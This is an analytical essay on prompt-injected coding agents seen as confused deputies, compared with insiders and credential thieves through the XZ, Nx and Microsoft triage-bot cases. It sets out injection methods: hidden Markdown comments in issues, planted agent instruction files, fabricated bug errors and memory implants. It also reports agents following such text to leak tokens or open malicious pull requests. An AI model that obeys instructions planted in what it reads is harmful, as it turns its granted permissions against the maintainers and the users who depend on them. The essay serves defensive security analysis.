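# Hijacked coding agents as confused deputies, compared with insiders and stolen credentials

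## How coding agents get authority and how outsiders' text reaches them

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase and uses tools to act on it, for example by editing files, running commands or proposing changes for a team to accept. Developers give these agents permissions because an agent that cannot change the code is of limited use. The agents also read text from people outside the team, such as bug reports, comments and web pages. An outsider can write instructions into that text, and if the agent follows them, the outsider gets a change made with permissions that somebody else granted. Prompt injection is the technique of placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. It is indirect when the attacker never uses the model's own user interface, which is the usual case with coding agents.

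Software teams already know about insiders who abuse valid access and outsiders who steal it. A coding agent under an outsider's direction resembles both in some ways. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) warn that agents without proper safeguards can act as "controllable insiders". Security engineers call a program that someone induces to misuse its permissions a confused deputy, a problem Norm Hardy illustrated in 1988 with a story about a compiler. Comparing these threats requires some knowledge of how code gets from a programmer to the people who run it, because each attacker has to get a change along that route.

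### From an edit to a release

Most of the evidence concerns GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code. A repository is a project's folder on such a site, with its files and their revision history. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the repository, so the main version stays unchanged. They save their work as commits, each of which records a change to one or more files, with a unique ID and a note of who made it and when. Someone without permission to write to a repository can still make a copy, called a fork, in their own account.

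To get work into the main version, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the branch's commits. Collaborators read the differences, comment, and accept or reject the proposal. Merging adds the accepted changes to the main branch. According to GitHub's glossary, an administrator can protect that branch so nobody can merge until the required tests pass or the required reviewers approve. This protection is optional, and some projects don't use it. Later the team packages the code as a release, and users install it. If the project is a library that other software depends on, one bad merge can end up in many programs whose developers never looked at it.

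Continuous integration (CI) began as a way to build and test each code change as it came in. A CI workflow is a set of automated jobs that the code host runs on events such as a new issue (a bug report, question or request) or a new pull request. The jobs run on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. According to Microsoft, a runner may receive the repository's contents, cloud credentials, keys for outside services, and tokens for publishing packages to users, depending on how the team has configured the workflow.

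An access token is a string that software presents in place of a password. For CI, GitHub creates a new one at the start of each job. According to GitHub's documentation, this token works only in the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. A thief therefore has little time to use it, but the short lifetime doesn't stop a program that misuses the token during the job.

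### Where an agent's authority comes from

In the simplest arrangement, an agent runs on a developer's own machine with the developer's login. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, is an example. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its agents, Copilot CLI can by default reach only the folder where the developer started it and the folders below, and it asks for approval before it modifies files or runs commands that may be dangerous. The developer can turn off these requests with a single option, and people who want the agent to work unattended typically do.

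Without such limits, the agent can reach whatever the developer can. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that also writes code, as it stood in February 2026. It typically ran with all the privileges of the user's account, and its main session had no sandbox (a walled-off environment for running programs) by default. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for development teams, could steer a coding agent into reading sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

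A hosted agent, such as GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, runs on the code host's servers and has its own identity. The Copilot agent's commits name Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. It can change one repository per task and push to one branch, never the default one, so its work reaches the main version only through a merge. It responds only to people with write access to the repository.

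That last rule limits who may start the agent, but not whose text it reads. A maintainer may well assign it an issue that a stranger filed. A team can also set up automations that start the agent without a maintainer, either on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue (GitHub, *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*).

In the remaining arrangement, the agent runs inside a CI workflow and uses the job token. A team might have it label new issues, look for duplicates or review pull requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply ready-made components for this. In September 2026, a GitHub search reported in *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's component, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. Some of these workflows may be idle or closed to outsiders. If a workflow is open to outsiders, a stranger can start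 the agent by filing an issue, without anyone from the project being involved.

These arrangements share some infrastructure, since Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's CI system, but they differ in whose permissions apply. On GitHub, an application can make requests on behalf of a user, limited by both the user's permissions and its own, or as a bot, independently of any user. An agent on a laptop usually acts for one person, while an agent in a CI job acts for the project, and it may be hard to name anyone who asked for what the agent did.

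### The text that agents read

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) sorts the text in a repository by who writes it and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write the README, its introductory file, and the agents that read it include those of visitors who want to use the software. Anyone with a GitHub account can write issues, comments and pull requests on a public repository, and the agents that read them mostly belong to the maintainers. An outsider who wants to turn a project's agent against the project will therefore write an issue.

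Agents also take in outside text by less obvious routes. They read code comments in dependencies, the packages by other people that a project installs, and they fetch web pages while working on a task. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) raises the worry that an agent may have relied on documentation from a "sketchy website".

Many agents load an instruction file from the repository that sets out the project's conventions, and they give it more weight than ordinary content. Isbarov and colleagues showed that an outsider can supply this file by adding it to a pull request. The CI runner fetches the pull request's version of the repository, and the agent loads the outsider's file as trusted guidance before it reviews the outsider's code. All of this happens before anyone merges the pull request. The team ran its attacks in real workflows on temporary repositories, using the vendors' published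 configurations except for a changed trigger for Google's agent. Agents from all four providers tested were vulnerable to at least one attack that the team rated high in severity.

A person looking at the same issue may see nothing wrong. GitHub formats issues with Markdown, a simple notation that allows comments that don't appear on the displayed page. Most agents receive the raw text, including any comments, so an agent can read text that the maintainer doesn't see.

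Hiding the text gets it past people, but it works on the model because of how software assembles the model's input. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a developer asking an agent in the code editor VS Code what an issue contains. Along with the question, the editor sends the model relevant files from the project, information about the user, and definitions of all the tools the agent can use. When the agent fetches the issue, the stranger's text becomes part of the same input.

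David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that includes both the developer's instruction and the stranger's bug report.

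Developers can mark a passage as data and train a model to put its instructions ahead of anything in that passage. Both measures make an attack less likely to work, but neither offers the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items. They replayed the attacks offline against five models, using imitation tools that recorded the models' requests without executing them. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, the smallest and fastest, complied fully or partly with eight of the attacks, or 19%. The study collected only one response per model for each attack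 and left out injections in plain sight, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how exposed real projects are. The small model's result is still important because a small, fast model is the natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue.

An attacker may also do better than these 43 did by lying about the facts. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested a proprietary bug-fixing assistant, acting as someone who could only read the code and open issues. When the error messages in an issue did not match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as authoritative. The testers could invent an error, tell the assistant to change its working copy of the code to fit, and so influence the patch it proposed. A maintainer had to tag the issue before the assistant would start, and the developers had regarded that tag as consent to anything the assistant did next. That assumes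 too much, because part of the issue may be invisible to the person applying the tag.

### A feature request that steered a triage bot

In June 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team described an attack of this kind that it had observed on GitHub. The target repository belonged to a documentation project and used an AI triage bot to handle incoming issues. The bot started whenever a user opened an issue, and it had tools to search the repository, read its files and propose changes in a pull request.

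The attacker filed an issue that looked like a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry", meaning data about how software is running. The issue contained instructions for the bot to find a certain place in the documentation, add a block of markup there and open a pull request, and the bot followed them. The markup was invisible on the page, but on the published site it would have run a script in each visitor's browser and sent the attacker the session tokens that keep people logged in. The attacker never needed write access because the bot already had the tools to carry out the instructions.

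The target was a fork of a major open-source project. Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which texts worked before disclosing or exploiting the method. Any harm also depended on a maintainer or an automated process merging the pull request, and Microsoft describes token theft only as what would have happened after a merge. The case is good evidence that an issue can lead a bot to open a malicious pull request. It is weaker evidence about how many projects run a bot with so few restrictions, because a fork's owner controls its settings. It also does not show whether a reviewer would have caught the change.

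### Insider, thief and hijacked agent

A malicious insider is someone who knowingly misuses their authorised access, such as a maintainer who slips a backdoor into a release.

In a stolen-credential attack, an outsider uses someone else's password, token or key to act as that person or service. The rightful holder takes no part in the outsider's actions and may not know about them.

A hijacked agent carries out an outsider's instructions with authority that someone else legitimately gave it. The outsider does not need to log in as anyone else, and the person who gave the agent its authority does not need to intend harm.

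An attack that starts by hijacking an agent can become a stolen-credential attack. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 19 tried to make an agent give up secrets such as access tokens. An outsider who obtained a token this way could then use it without the agent.

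## What a confused deputy is and how well a hijacked agent fits the definition

A hijacked agent has valid permissions and uses them for someone who lacks them. Ordinary programs can do the same, and the standard account of the problem is Hardy's 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### Hardy's compiler

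Tymshare had a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

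SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

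The operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, and the customer had only typed a file name where the compiler accepted one.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the programmer wrote the output code before SYSX had its name, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler each time a new one arrived. The output code was correct when the programmer wrote it and became wrong the day the compiler got its licence. Someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file to discover the problem.

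Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. Customers who ran it lent it their own permissions, and Tymshare had given it the licence. The compiler should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file.

The engineers then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which authority a request relied on. The compiler could now ask to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the request would fail, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities. Programs also had permissions over things other than files, under separate mechanisms, and Hardy reports that nobody saw an obvious way to generalise the fix. The rules for opening a file already contained fourteen "and"s and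 "or"s when he last wrote them down.

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT from the start, and each customer would give it a capability for the output file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give the compiler, so the compiler wouldn't have to check who may write to which file.

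A narrower licence would have saved the billing information, since the compiler had no reason to write to BILL. But the compiler had to be able to write to STAT, so a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the output file. Hardy points out that any other solution needs to protect STAT too.

### Ambient authority

Most computers decide who may do what with access control lists (ACLs) rather than capabilities. An ACL records which users or programs may use a resource. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks the program's identity and allows or refuses the request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to go through.

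Miller and his co-authors argue that ACLs and capabilities are different systems, though many people in computer security thought of them as two ways to write down the same table of permissions. Their paper lists seven properties that separate the systems, two of which bear on confused deputies. "No ambient authority" means that a program must select the authority it uses for each access. "No designation without authority" means that naming a resource always conveys the permission to use it. A system with the second property also has the first, because every request includes its own permission.

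Removing ambient authority helps, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose the compiler has its own key to STAT for statistics and receives a separate key from the customer for debugging output. It is safe as long as it keeps track of what each key is for and uses it only for that purpose. If it instead tries every key on a file until one works, the confused deputy problem returns. Combining names with permissions gives stronger protection, because outsiders cannot name something they have no permission to use. Even then, as Miller and colleagues put it, no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs.

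In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller (2026) started, Alan Karp wrote that many of the people he works with on the safety of AI agents mistake the confused deputy problem for a bug in the deputy. He also wrote that least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs, has nothing to do with the problem. That is a little strong, since a narrower licence would have protected BILL. But STAT supports his point, because a deputy needs some authority to do its job and an attacker can target that authority.

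A coding agent that can run shell commands has broad ambient authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a capability system for such agents, points out that an unrestricted command can read secrets, install packages, reach the network and rewrite a project's history, all with the user's privileges. Nothing in the command shows whether the user or a stranger's bug report prompted it.

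### What an access list cannot see

Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access control lists (ACLs) do not solve his problem. Tyler Close took up the question in *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories. He argued that an ACL system cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority something happens. Those decisions depend on who asked for what, and that information gets lost as one program passes a message to the next.

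Close (2009) gave a worked example on a web-standards mailing list that June. A photo site and a printing service keep their files with the same storage service. When the photo site asks for a print, the printing service creates an empty file in storage, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with the file's address. The photo site then tells the storage service to copy the customer's photo to that address.

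A dishonest printing service can reply with the address of a different photo that the customer already has in storage. The photo site passes the address along as before. The storage service checks whether the photo site may write there and allows it, because the photo belongs to the site. The copy overwrites the customer's other photo. The printing service had no permission to touch that photo, but it chose the address, and the request to the storage service did not show this.

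Ian Hickson, also in the discussion, objected that the photo site had simply trusted hostile input. Close asked him what check it should have made. Comparing the address with a list of the site's own files would repeat the repair Hardy rejected, with a special rule for each sensitive file. Close preferred web addresses that contain an unguessable secret and so work as capabilities. The printing service could then name a photo only if somebody had given it that photo's secret address.

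### The same story with a coding agent

The agent corresponds to the compiler. Its job token, or its developer's login, corresponds to the home files license, and the source code and secrets it can reach correspond to the files in SYSX. The outsider who writes an issue corresponds to the customer, and the issue contains the equivalent of the file name. The code host does what Tymshare's operating system did. It receives a request with a valid token, looks up what the token allows, and carries out the request without checking the issue that led to it.

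| What the program asks for | The check that the system makes | The check that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Write debugging output to BILL | May the compiler write to BILL? Yes | May the customer who named BILL write to it? No |
| Copy a photo over another photo | May the photo site write there? Yes | May the printing service, which supplied the address, write there? No |
| Read a secret because an issue asked for it | May the agent's job read the secret? Yes | May the person who filed the issue read it? No |
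| Open a pull request because an issue asked for it | May the agent open one? Yes | May the person who filed the issue open one? Yes, from a fork, but not in the agent's name |

The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same gap in agents, whose static permissions do not distinguish actions a developer requested from actions that malicious content triggered. It lists as an open problem how to make an agent's authority depend on both its permissions and the source of the instruction.

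A formal definition makes it possible to test particular cases. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions for a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), where r is a right over some object o:

1. U does not have (o, r).
2. D has (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (o, r).

An attack in which an outsider gets a CI agent to reveal an access token meets all four conditions, if a GitHub issue counts as a request. Many of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub aimed to do this.

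The triage bot that Microsoft described fits the definition less well. It opened a malicious pull request because it followed instructions in a stranger's issue, but anyone with a GitHub account can usually propose a change to a public project from a fork. The stranger therefore already had the right to open a pull request, and if that is the privilege in question, the first condition fails. However, the stranger could not open one as the project's own bot. Gaining that ability is important if the maintainers review the bot's proposals less carefully than a stranger's, or if an automated process merges them. Otherwise, the stranger gains little.

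### A file name or a whole goal

Hardy's customer chose only the name of the file that would receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler's programmer had settled everything else, so the worst the customer could do was send that output to the wrong file. An outsider who hijacks an agent can influence which files it opens, what it writes in them and what it does next, and the attacker in the Microsoft case dictated all three.

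Web browsers are a closer precedent. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* points out that a browser acts for its user, with the user's passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a complete request to another site, such as an email service, and the browser adds the cookies that identify the user. The usual defence is to put an unguessable secret in the email service's own form. Without the secret, the hostile page cannot construct a request that the service will accept.

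That defence relies on the browser to keep the two pages apart, but a language model puts everything it reads into one sequence. An agent that has read both the genuine form and the hostile page can therefore combine the secret with the attacker's instructions.

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) examines how far capabilities can help when an attacker controls something other than a name. Using a small model programming language, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. A program meets the definition if, for every memory location that an attacker wants to change, either nothing the attacker does affects the final value, or the attacker could have written that value there directly.

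A simplified version of Hardy's compiler passes this test only with capabilities, because the attacker can then no longer obtain a reference to the protected file to give to the compiler. Rajani and his co-authors call an attack that uses such a reference explicit designation.

They then describe programs that fail even with capabilities. In one, a trusted program copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker cannot. The program holds a proper capability for the protected location, so every check succeeds, but the attacker has chosen the value. They suggest SQL injection through a web server as a real case. In another, the trusted program writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting that the attacker controls. The attacker decides the result without naming anything or supplying either number. They call this implicit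 designation.

A hijacked coding agent can fit either case. An outsider who files an issue requesting a particular secret designates a resource, much as Hardy's customer did. An outsider who reports a false bug may not need to designate anything, because the maintainer has already told the agent to repair the code and the agent properly holds write access to it. The outsider only has to influence what the agent writes. Eykholt and colleagues did this to IBM's bug-fixing assistant by inventing errors that shaped the patch it proposed. Capabilities could have kept the assistant from accessing unrelated files, but they could not have revealed that the errors were invented.

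Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop every confused deputy attack if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change. They concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A coding agent under this restriction would have no write access to the code.

Provenance tracking works better. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that went into it and refuses to write a value with a low label to a protected location. A weaker version tracks only direct copying, so it misses the case of 41 and 42. The full version also tracks the effect of each branch in the program, and it prevents all confused deputy attacks in the paper's model language. This comes close to the missing check in the table because it checks whose data influenced an action.

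However, outsiders often ought to have some influence. Rajani and colleagues retell Hardy's story with a compiler that also writes the customer's bill. In their version, even an honest customer affects the billing file, because the charge depends on the program the customer submits. They allow for this by letting a programmer endorse a section of code, which exempts it from the test. A programmer can safely endorse a function that computes a charge, because it can produce nothing else. Safely endorsing an agent that repairs bugs is much harder, because the maintainer wants the bug report to affect the patch, and nobody can list beforehand all the acceptable ways it could do so.

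A language model also makes the labels less useful. Each token it produces may depend on everything it has read, so once it has read a stranger's comment, a cautious system would have to give the lowest label to all of its later output. Some agent designs, such as CaMeL, try to avoid this by keeping outsiders' text away from the component that decides what to do.

### An agent that has only its developer's authority

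Hardy's compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each. An agent in a CI workflow can be in the same position, because a stranger's issue starts it and the project supplies its token. An agent on a laptop usually has only one source of authority, because the developer starts it and it uses the developer's login for everything.

Hardy mentions a situation like this only in parentheses, as the "companion problem" in systems built on access lists. A person who runs a program gives it their authority, and Hardy says Trojan horses use this. A Trojan horse is a program that someone runs for its advertised purpose and that does something else with their permissions.

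The author of a Trojan horse puts the harmful instructions into the program, while a coding agent normally comes from an honest vendor and reads the harmful instructions later. The text it reads is therefore more like the Trojan horse, and the agent is more like the computer that runs it. The hidden text on Azure DevOps that Underhill reported worked this way. The text may even be in the project's own files. *Authority Is Not a String* treats a repository's README, its instruction file for agents and its stored prompt templates as untrusted.

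The distinction affects which defences work. If a CI agent acts for a stranger, the system can check whether the stranger has permission, and refuse if not. The same check doesn't help when an agent acts for a developer, because the developer does have permission. The system would have to check the permissions of whoever wrote the text that hijacked the agent, and it has probably never identified that person.

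Capabilities can still limit the harm from a Trojan horse, though in a different way than in Hardy's compiler story. The person who starts a program can give it only a few capabilities for the task. Miller and colleagues observe that ACL systems make this difficult in practice because they attach permissions to user accounts, so every program a person runs gets all of the account's permissions. Capability systems give each running program its own permissions. A developer could then let an agent edit one project without also giving it access to a cloud account.

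### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers disagree on whether prompt injection makes an agent a confused deputy. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for cases in which the person giving the order lacks a permission that the agent has. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has logged in and is entitled to use the agent, but has no access to the personnel database. The agent has access and answers the request.

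They define indirect prompt injection separately, by two conditions. The agent followed an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, an instruction to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the task, so it is harmless. An email that tells a summarising agent to send out all the customer data meets both conditions.

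*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that someone manipulates, "via injected content", into using that authority toward an attacker's goal. The definition applies whether or not the user who started the agent had permission. The paper lists an agent that exceeds the permissions its task requires as a separate threat, even when injected text causes that too.

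Siu and colleagues distinguish confused deputies from indirect prompt injection, but attacks with the same text and the same damage can be classified differently depending on who starts the agent. Suppose a stranger files an issue that automatically starts an agent in a CI workflow. The stranger has logged in to GitHub, has in effect made the request, and lacks the agent's permissions, so this looks like a confused deputy. If instead the agent starts only when a maintainer assigns it the issue, the maintainer is the user and has all the necessary permissions, so the attack counts as indirect prompt injection.

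Their account has another problem, which matters for bug reports. They imagine a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But part of the formula that combines their conditions accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would accept the page's choice of card. It would also accept the instructions in a false bug report, since a patch for an invented error looks exactly like the work the maintainer asked for.

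Other authors define the term differently. *Approval Laundering* (2026) studies harnesses, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. It uses "confused deputy" for a harness that fails to recheck a person's approval against the action it is about to execute, and it describes indirect prompt injection as "related but distinct". That kind of failure can happen without an outsider. Karp's short definition, in the thread that Miller started, is that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This covers an issue that points the agent to a secret, but it does not obviously cover a false bug report, where the maintainer designated the code and the stranger only influenced the repair.

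In the broad sense, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use that authority for a party who lacks it. This sense is more useful for comparing hijacked agents with insiders and credential thieves, because it focuses on how much more an outsider can do through the agent than alone, and that difference exists no matter who started the agent. The narrower definition is better for choosing a defence, because it identifies the cases in which checking the user's permissions would have been enough.

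### "Inherently confusable"

David C accepts the comparison with Hardy's problem but doubts that the original fix will work, because he thinks a language model is "inherently confusable" in a way that an ordinary confused deputy is not. He concludes that developers should expect some attacks to succeed, reduce their likelihood and impact, and consider whether to use a model at all if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

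The compiler's programmer knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output. With capabilities, the programmer could attach the right permission to each, and no customer's input could rearrange the program. Miller and colleagues require a deputy to keep each authority together with its purpose, which ordinary code can do reliably. A model, however, doesn't handle the maintainer's instructions and a stranger's in separate code. If it holds one capability for reading secrets and another for posting comments, a persuasive issue may get it to read a secret and publish it, using a valid request for each step.

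The main reply, from Dantuluri and Sundi, is that the model does not have to keep authorities separate itself. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. Software outside the model must make every permission decision. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the model can be fooled, because the software that checks its requests never reads the attacker's persuasive text.

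They built a broker of about 160 lines of Python that checks each request against a narrow, short-lived token. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent (an agent given part of another agent's work) could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker in place. Without it, the attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment. They ran the simulation in their own environment, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The result also follows largely from the design, because the broker limits an agent to the one or two actions its token permits. Still, it shows that confinement can hold when the model has failed completely, which David C's argument might seem to rule out.

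David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a model and that limit what the system can do. His claim is about the model, and the reply from Dantuluri and Sundi is about the software around it, so both can be right. Neither approach prevents the harm an agent can do within its proper authority. A broker can stop a bug-fixing agent from reading a cloud password or touching another repository. But it must let the agent write to the file that the maintainer asked it to repair, so the agent can still put a flaw there.

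David C also cites a rule, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level when it processes information from that party. The rule restores the missing check, because an agent that has read a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do. It also makes the agent much less useful, since a stranger cannot push a fix to the project's own branches.

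## The three kinds of attack compared stage by stage

A malicious insider, a credential thief and a hijacker can all get the same bad change into the same project, but each does different work. Two well-known cases show this, as does a case Microsoft observed in which a feature request steered a triage bot.

XZ Utils is a compression library that comes with most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, became a maintainer, and put a backdoor into two releases in early 2024. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects. In August 2025 attackers stole a token for publishing Nx to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and used it to release malicious versions of Nx.

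### Gaining access

An insider has to get a job or, in open source, earn the maintainers' trust. Jia Tan did useful work for about two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. An attempt like this can fail because the project never gives the newcomer any permissions. If it succeeds, the insider leaves a long record under one name, which may be false.

A thief needs a password, token or key. The Nx attackers got theirs through a CI workflow that ran part of a pull request's title as a command. A stolen credential may have expired, or the service may require a second proof of identity. If the credential works, the service may record a login or request from an unfamiliar place.

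A hijacker posts text where an agent will read it. They may need their own account to file an issue, but they never log in as anyone with authority over the project. The attempt fails if the agent never reads the text, or reads it and carries on with its task, as most of the models in Nakibly and Babo's test did. The hijacker leaves behind the text and the name of the account that posted it.

Dantuluri and Sundi treat token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats that need different defences. A system can defend against theft by tying each token to the program that received it. In their tests, a stolen token then worked only if the attacker could also present that program's identity. This defence does not stop a hijacked agent, which uses its own token from the place where it normally runs.

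### Learning the system

Insiders already know much of what they need, because reading the code is part of their work. They also know which colleagues review carefully. Opening projects unrelated to their job may attract attention, but most of their reading looks ordinary in the records.

A credential thief has to explore. They can list what the account has access to, look at the results and decide what to try next. Each step gives somebody a chance to notice the intrusion, and the owner may change the password before the thief finds anything useful.

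A hijacker studies the project from outside. In a public repository they can read the code, the workflow files and often the agent's instruction file, so they can work out which agent runs and what starts it. They can't see secrets or private settings. Sometimes the agent fills in what the hijacker doesn't know. In Microsoft's case, the feature request left the bot to find the right place in the documentation.

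A hijacker can also rehearse by running the same agent on a copy of the project. Reading public pages and rehearsing on a private copy both leave almost no trace. A rehearsal on a public fork, which is what Microsoft believes it saw, is visible to anyone.

### Making the change

The insider writes the change and can take as long as they like to disguise it. Jia Tan hid part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. The backdoor still slowed remote logins enough for Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, to investigate and find it. The commits remain under the insider's name.

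The thief also makes the change personally, within the limits of the stolen account. The Nx attackers had a publishing token, so they didn't need to alter the Nx repository. They published their code straight to npm, in a release with no matching source code. When a thief does commit to a repository, the commit is recorded under the victim's name.

A hijacker has to rely on the agent to write the code. The agent may refuse, misunderstand the instructions, stop halfway or lack a tool that the plan requires. The hijacker normally can't test or correct the result before the agent submits it. The commit names the agent, sometimes with a developer as co-author, and the session may have left a log.

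### Getting the change accepted

Colleagues tend to trust an insider, who may also have the right to merge or publish. Jia Tan could prepare releases without anyone else's approval. On a project that requires a second reviewer, an insider has to fool or recruit that reviewer, whose approval stays on record.

A thief who steals a publishing token can skip review, as the Nx attackers did. A thief with an ordinary developer's account has to get past the same reviewers as the developer, and the developer may notice notifications about work they didn't do. Publishing directly is quick but conspicuous, and npm removed the malicious Nx versions within hours.

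To get code merged, the hijacker depends on whoever or whatever handles the agent's pull requests. If a reviewer asks why the agent added a piece of markup, the hijacker cannot reply as the agent. They can post another comment and hope that the agent reads it, but that puts more of their text in public view. Their task is easier if the team merges the agent's work with little review. If they only want a secret, they don't need anyone to accept the pull request, because the damage happens when the agent reveals the secret.

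### Keeping access

An insider keeps access by keeping the job and behaving normally. A credential thief tries to create more tokens or accounts before the owner notices the theft, but each new one gives the owner another chance to detect it. The Nx attackers collected other people's credentials through their malicious releases, then used some of the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

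A hijacker's control usually ends with the session. The injected text stays where it is but has no further effect unless an agent reads it again. To keep control for longer, the hijacker has to get the agent to store something. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes a passing injection, whose instructions must be supplied again each time, from an implant in an agent's memory, startup prompt, plugins or configuration. An implant can stay inactive until a later event triggers it. A careful maintainer could also read it, because it is stored, whereas a passing injection may leave only the log on the agent's side.

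A backdoor that reaches users keeps working even if its author loses access, so an attacker of any kind may not need to keep that access.

### Being removed

A project can close an insider's accounts and then review everything they contributed, which in Jia Tan's case spanned more than two years. It can revoke a stolen token, but it must also find any new tokens the thief created.

The only account the team can close against a hijacker is the one that posted the text, and the hijacker can open another. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can cancel an agent's token and every token derived from it. This stops the agent, but the hijacker never held the token, and a replacement agent will be just as exposed if it reads the same issue. The team has to remove the text or change what the agent reads and is allowed to do.

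An implant makes cleanup harder. Matsuoka imagines a company whose agents have picked up a dormant rule that an email later activates. Deleting the email leaves the rule in memory, and replacing the model leaves any malicious plugin in place. Researchers have demonstrated the parts of this scenario separately, but Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that combined them all.

| Stage | Malicious insider | Credential thief | Hijacker |
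|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Earns a trusted position; may never get one; leaves a long record under one name | Steals a secret; expiry or a second login check may block it; leaves activity from an unfamiliar place | Posts text; the agent may not read or follow it; leaves the text and the posting account |
| Learning the system | Knows it from work; may stray too far from their job; leaves ordinary-looking reads | Explores with the account; may run out of time; leaves unusual reads | Studies public files and rehearses; cannot see private settings; leaves little |
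| Making the change | Writes it; side effects may expose it; leaves commits in their own name | Writes it within the account's limits; leaves a commit or release in the victim's name | Has the agent write it; the agent may refuse or fail; leaves a commit in the agent's or developer's name |
| Getting it accepted | Relies on trust or merge rights; a second reviewer may object; leaves an approval record | Bypasses or passes review; the owner may notice; leaves an unexplained release or request | Relies on how the team treats the agent's work; cannot answer as the agent; leaves a pull request |
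| Keeping access | Stays in the job; may lose it; leaves more ordinary work | Adds tokens or accounts; the owner may find them; leaves a record of each | Needs the agent to reread the text or store it; the session may end first; may leave an implant |
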